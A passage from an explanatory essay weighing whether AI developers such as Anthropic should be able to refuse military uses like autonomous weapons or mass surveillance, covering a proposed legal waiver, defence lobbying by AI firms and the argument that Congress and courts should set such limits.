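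The government can answer that it can run such tests itself. Armies sometimes use equipment beyond its rated limits because the alternative is worse, and a commander who knows the risk may reasonably accept it. This answer is good when soldiers bear the danger, but weaker when the danger falls on civilians near the target, who have not accepted it. Slotkin's waiver is a compromise that allows an exception only if the weapon's error rate is no higher than a trained human operator's. A public official would then judge the product's fitness by a standard set in law.

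Arguing that a model is unfit for the job works much less well as a defence of the surveillance limit. A model may be very good at building profiles of a whole population, which is part of the problem. The seller has to argue that it has the right to refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, even if the law allows it. Most people accept that an ordinary business has that right, but they may be less comfortable with it when the government can't get the product elsewhere.

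Companies already influence military policy in other ways, including lobbying. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI firms with Pentagon ties raised their defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Anyone who objects to a company influencing policy by refusing a use should also object to it lobbying for looser rules. Voters can at least see and debate a published restriction more easily than a private meeting with a senator.

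The objection about private power is weakest when the government has other suppliers. If six companies will sell the Pentagon what Anthropic refuses to sell, Anthropic has decided only what its own staff will work on. If every developer refuses, the limit holds, but a few executives have in effect made the decision for the country. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should decide these questions instead. A statute could forbid a use for every supplier or expressly allow it, and a company that objected to an allowed use could still decline to sell.
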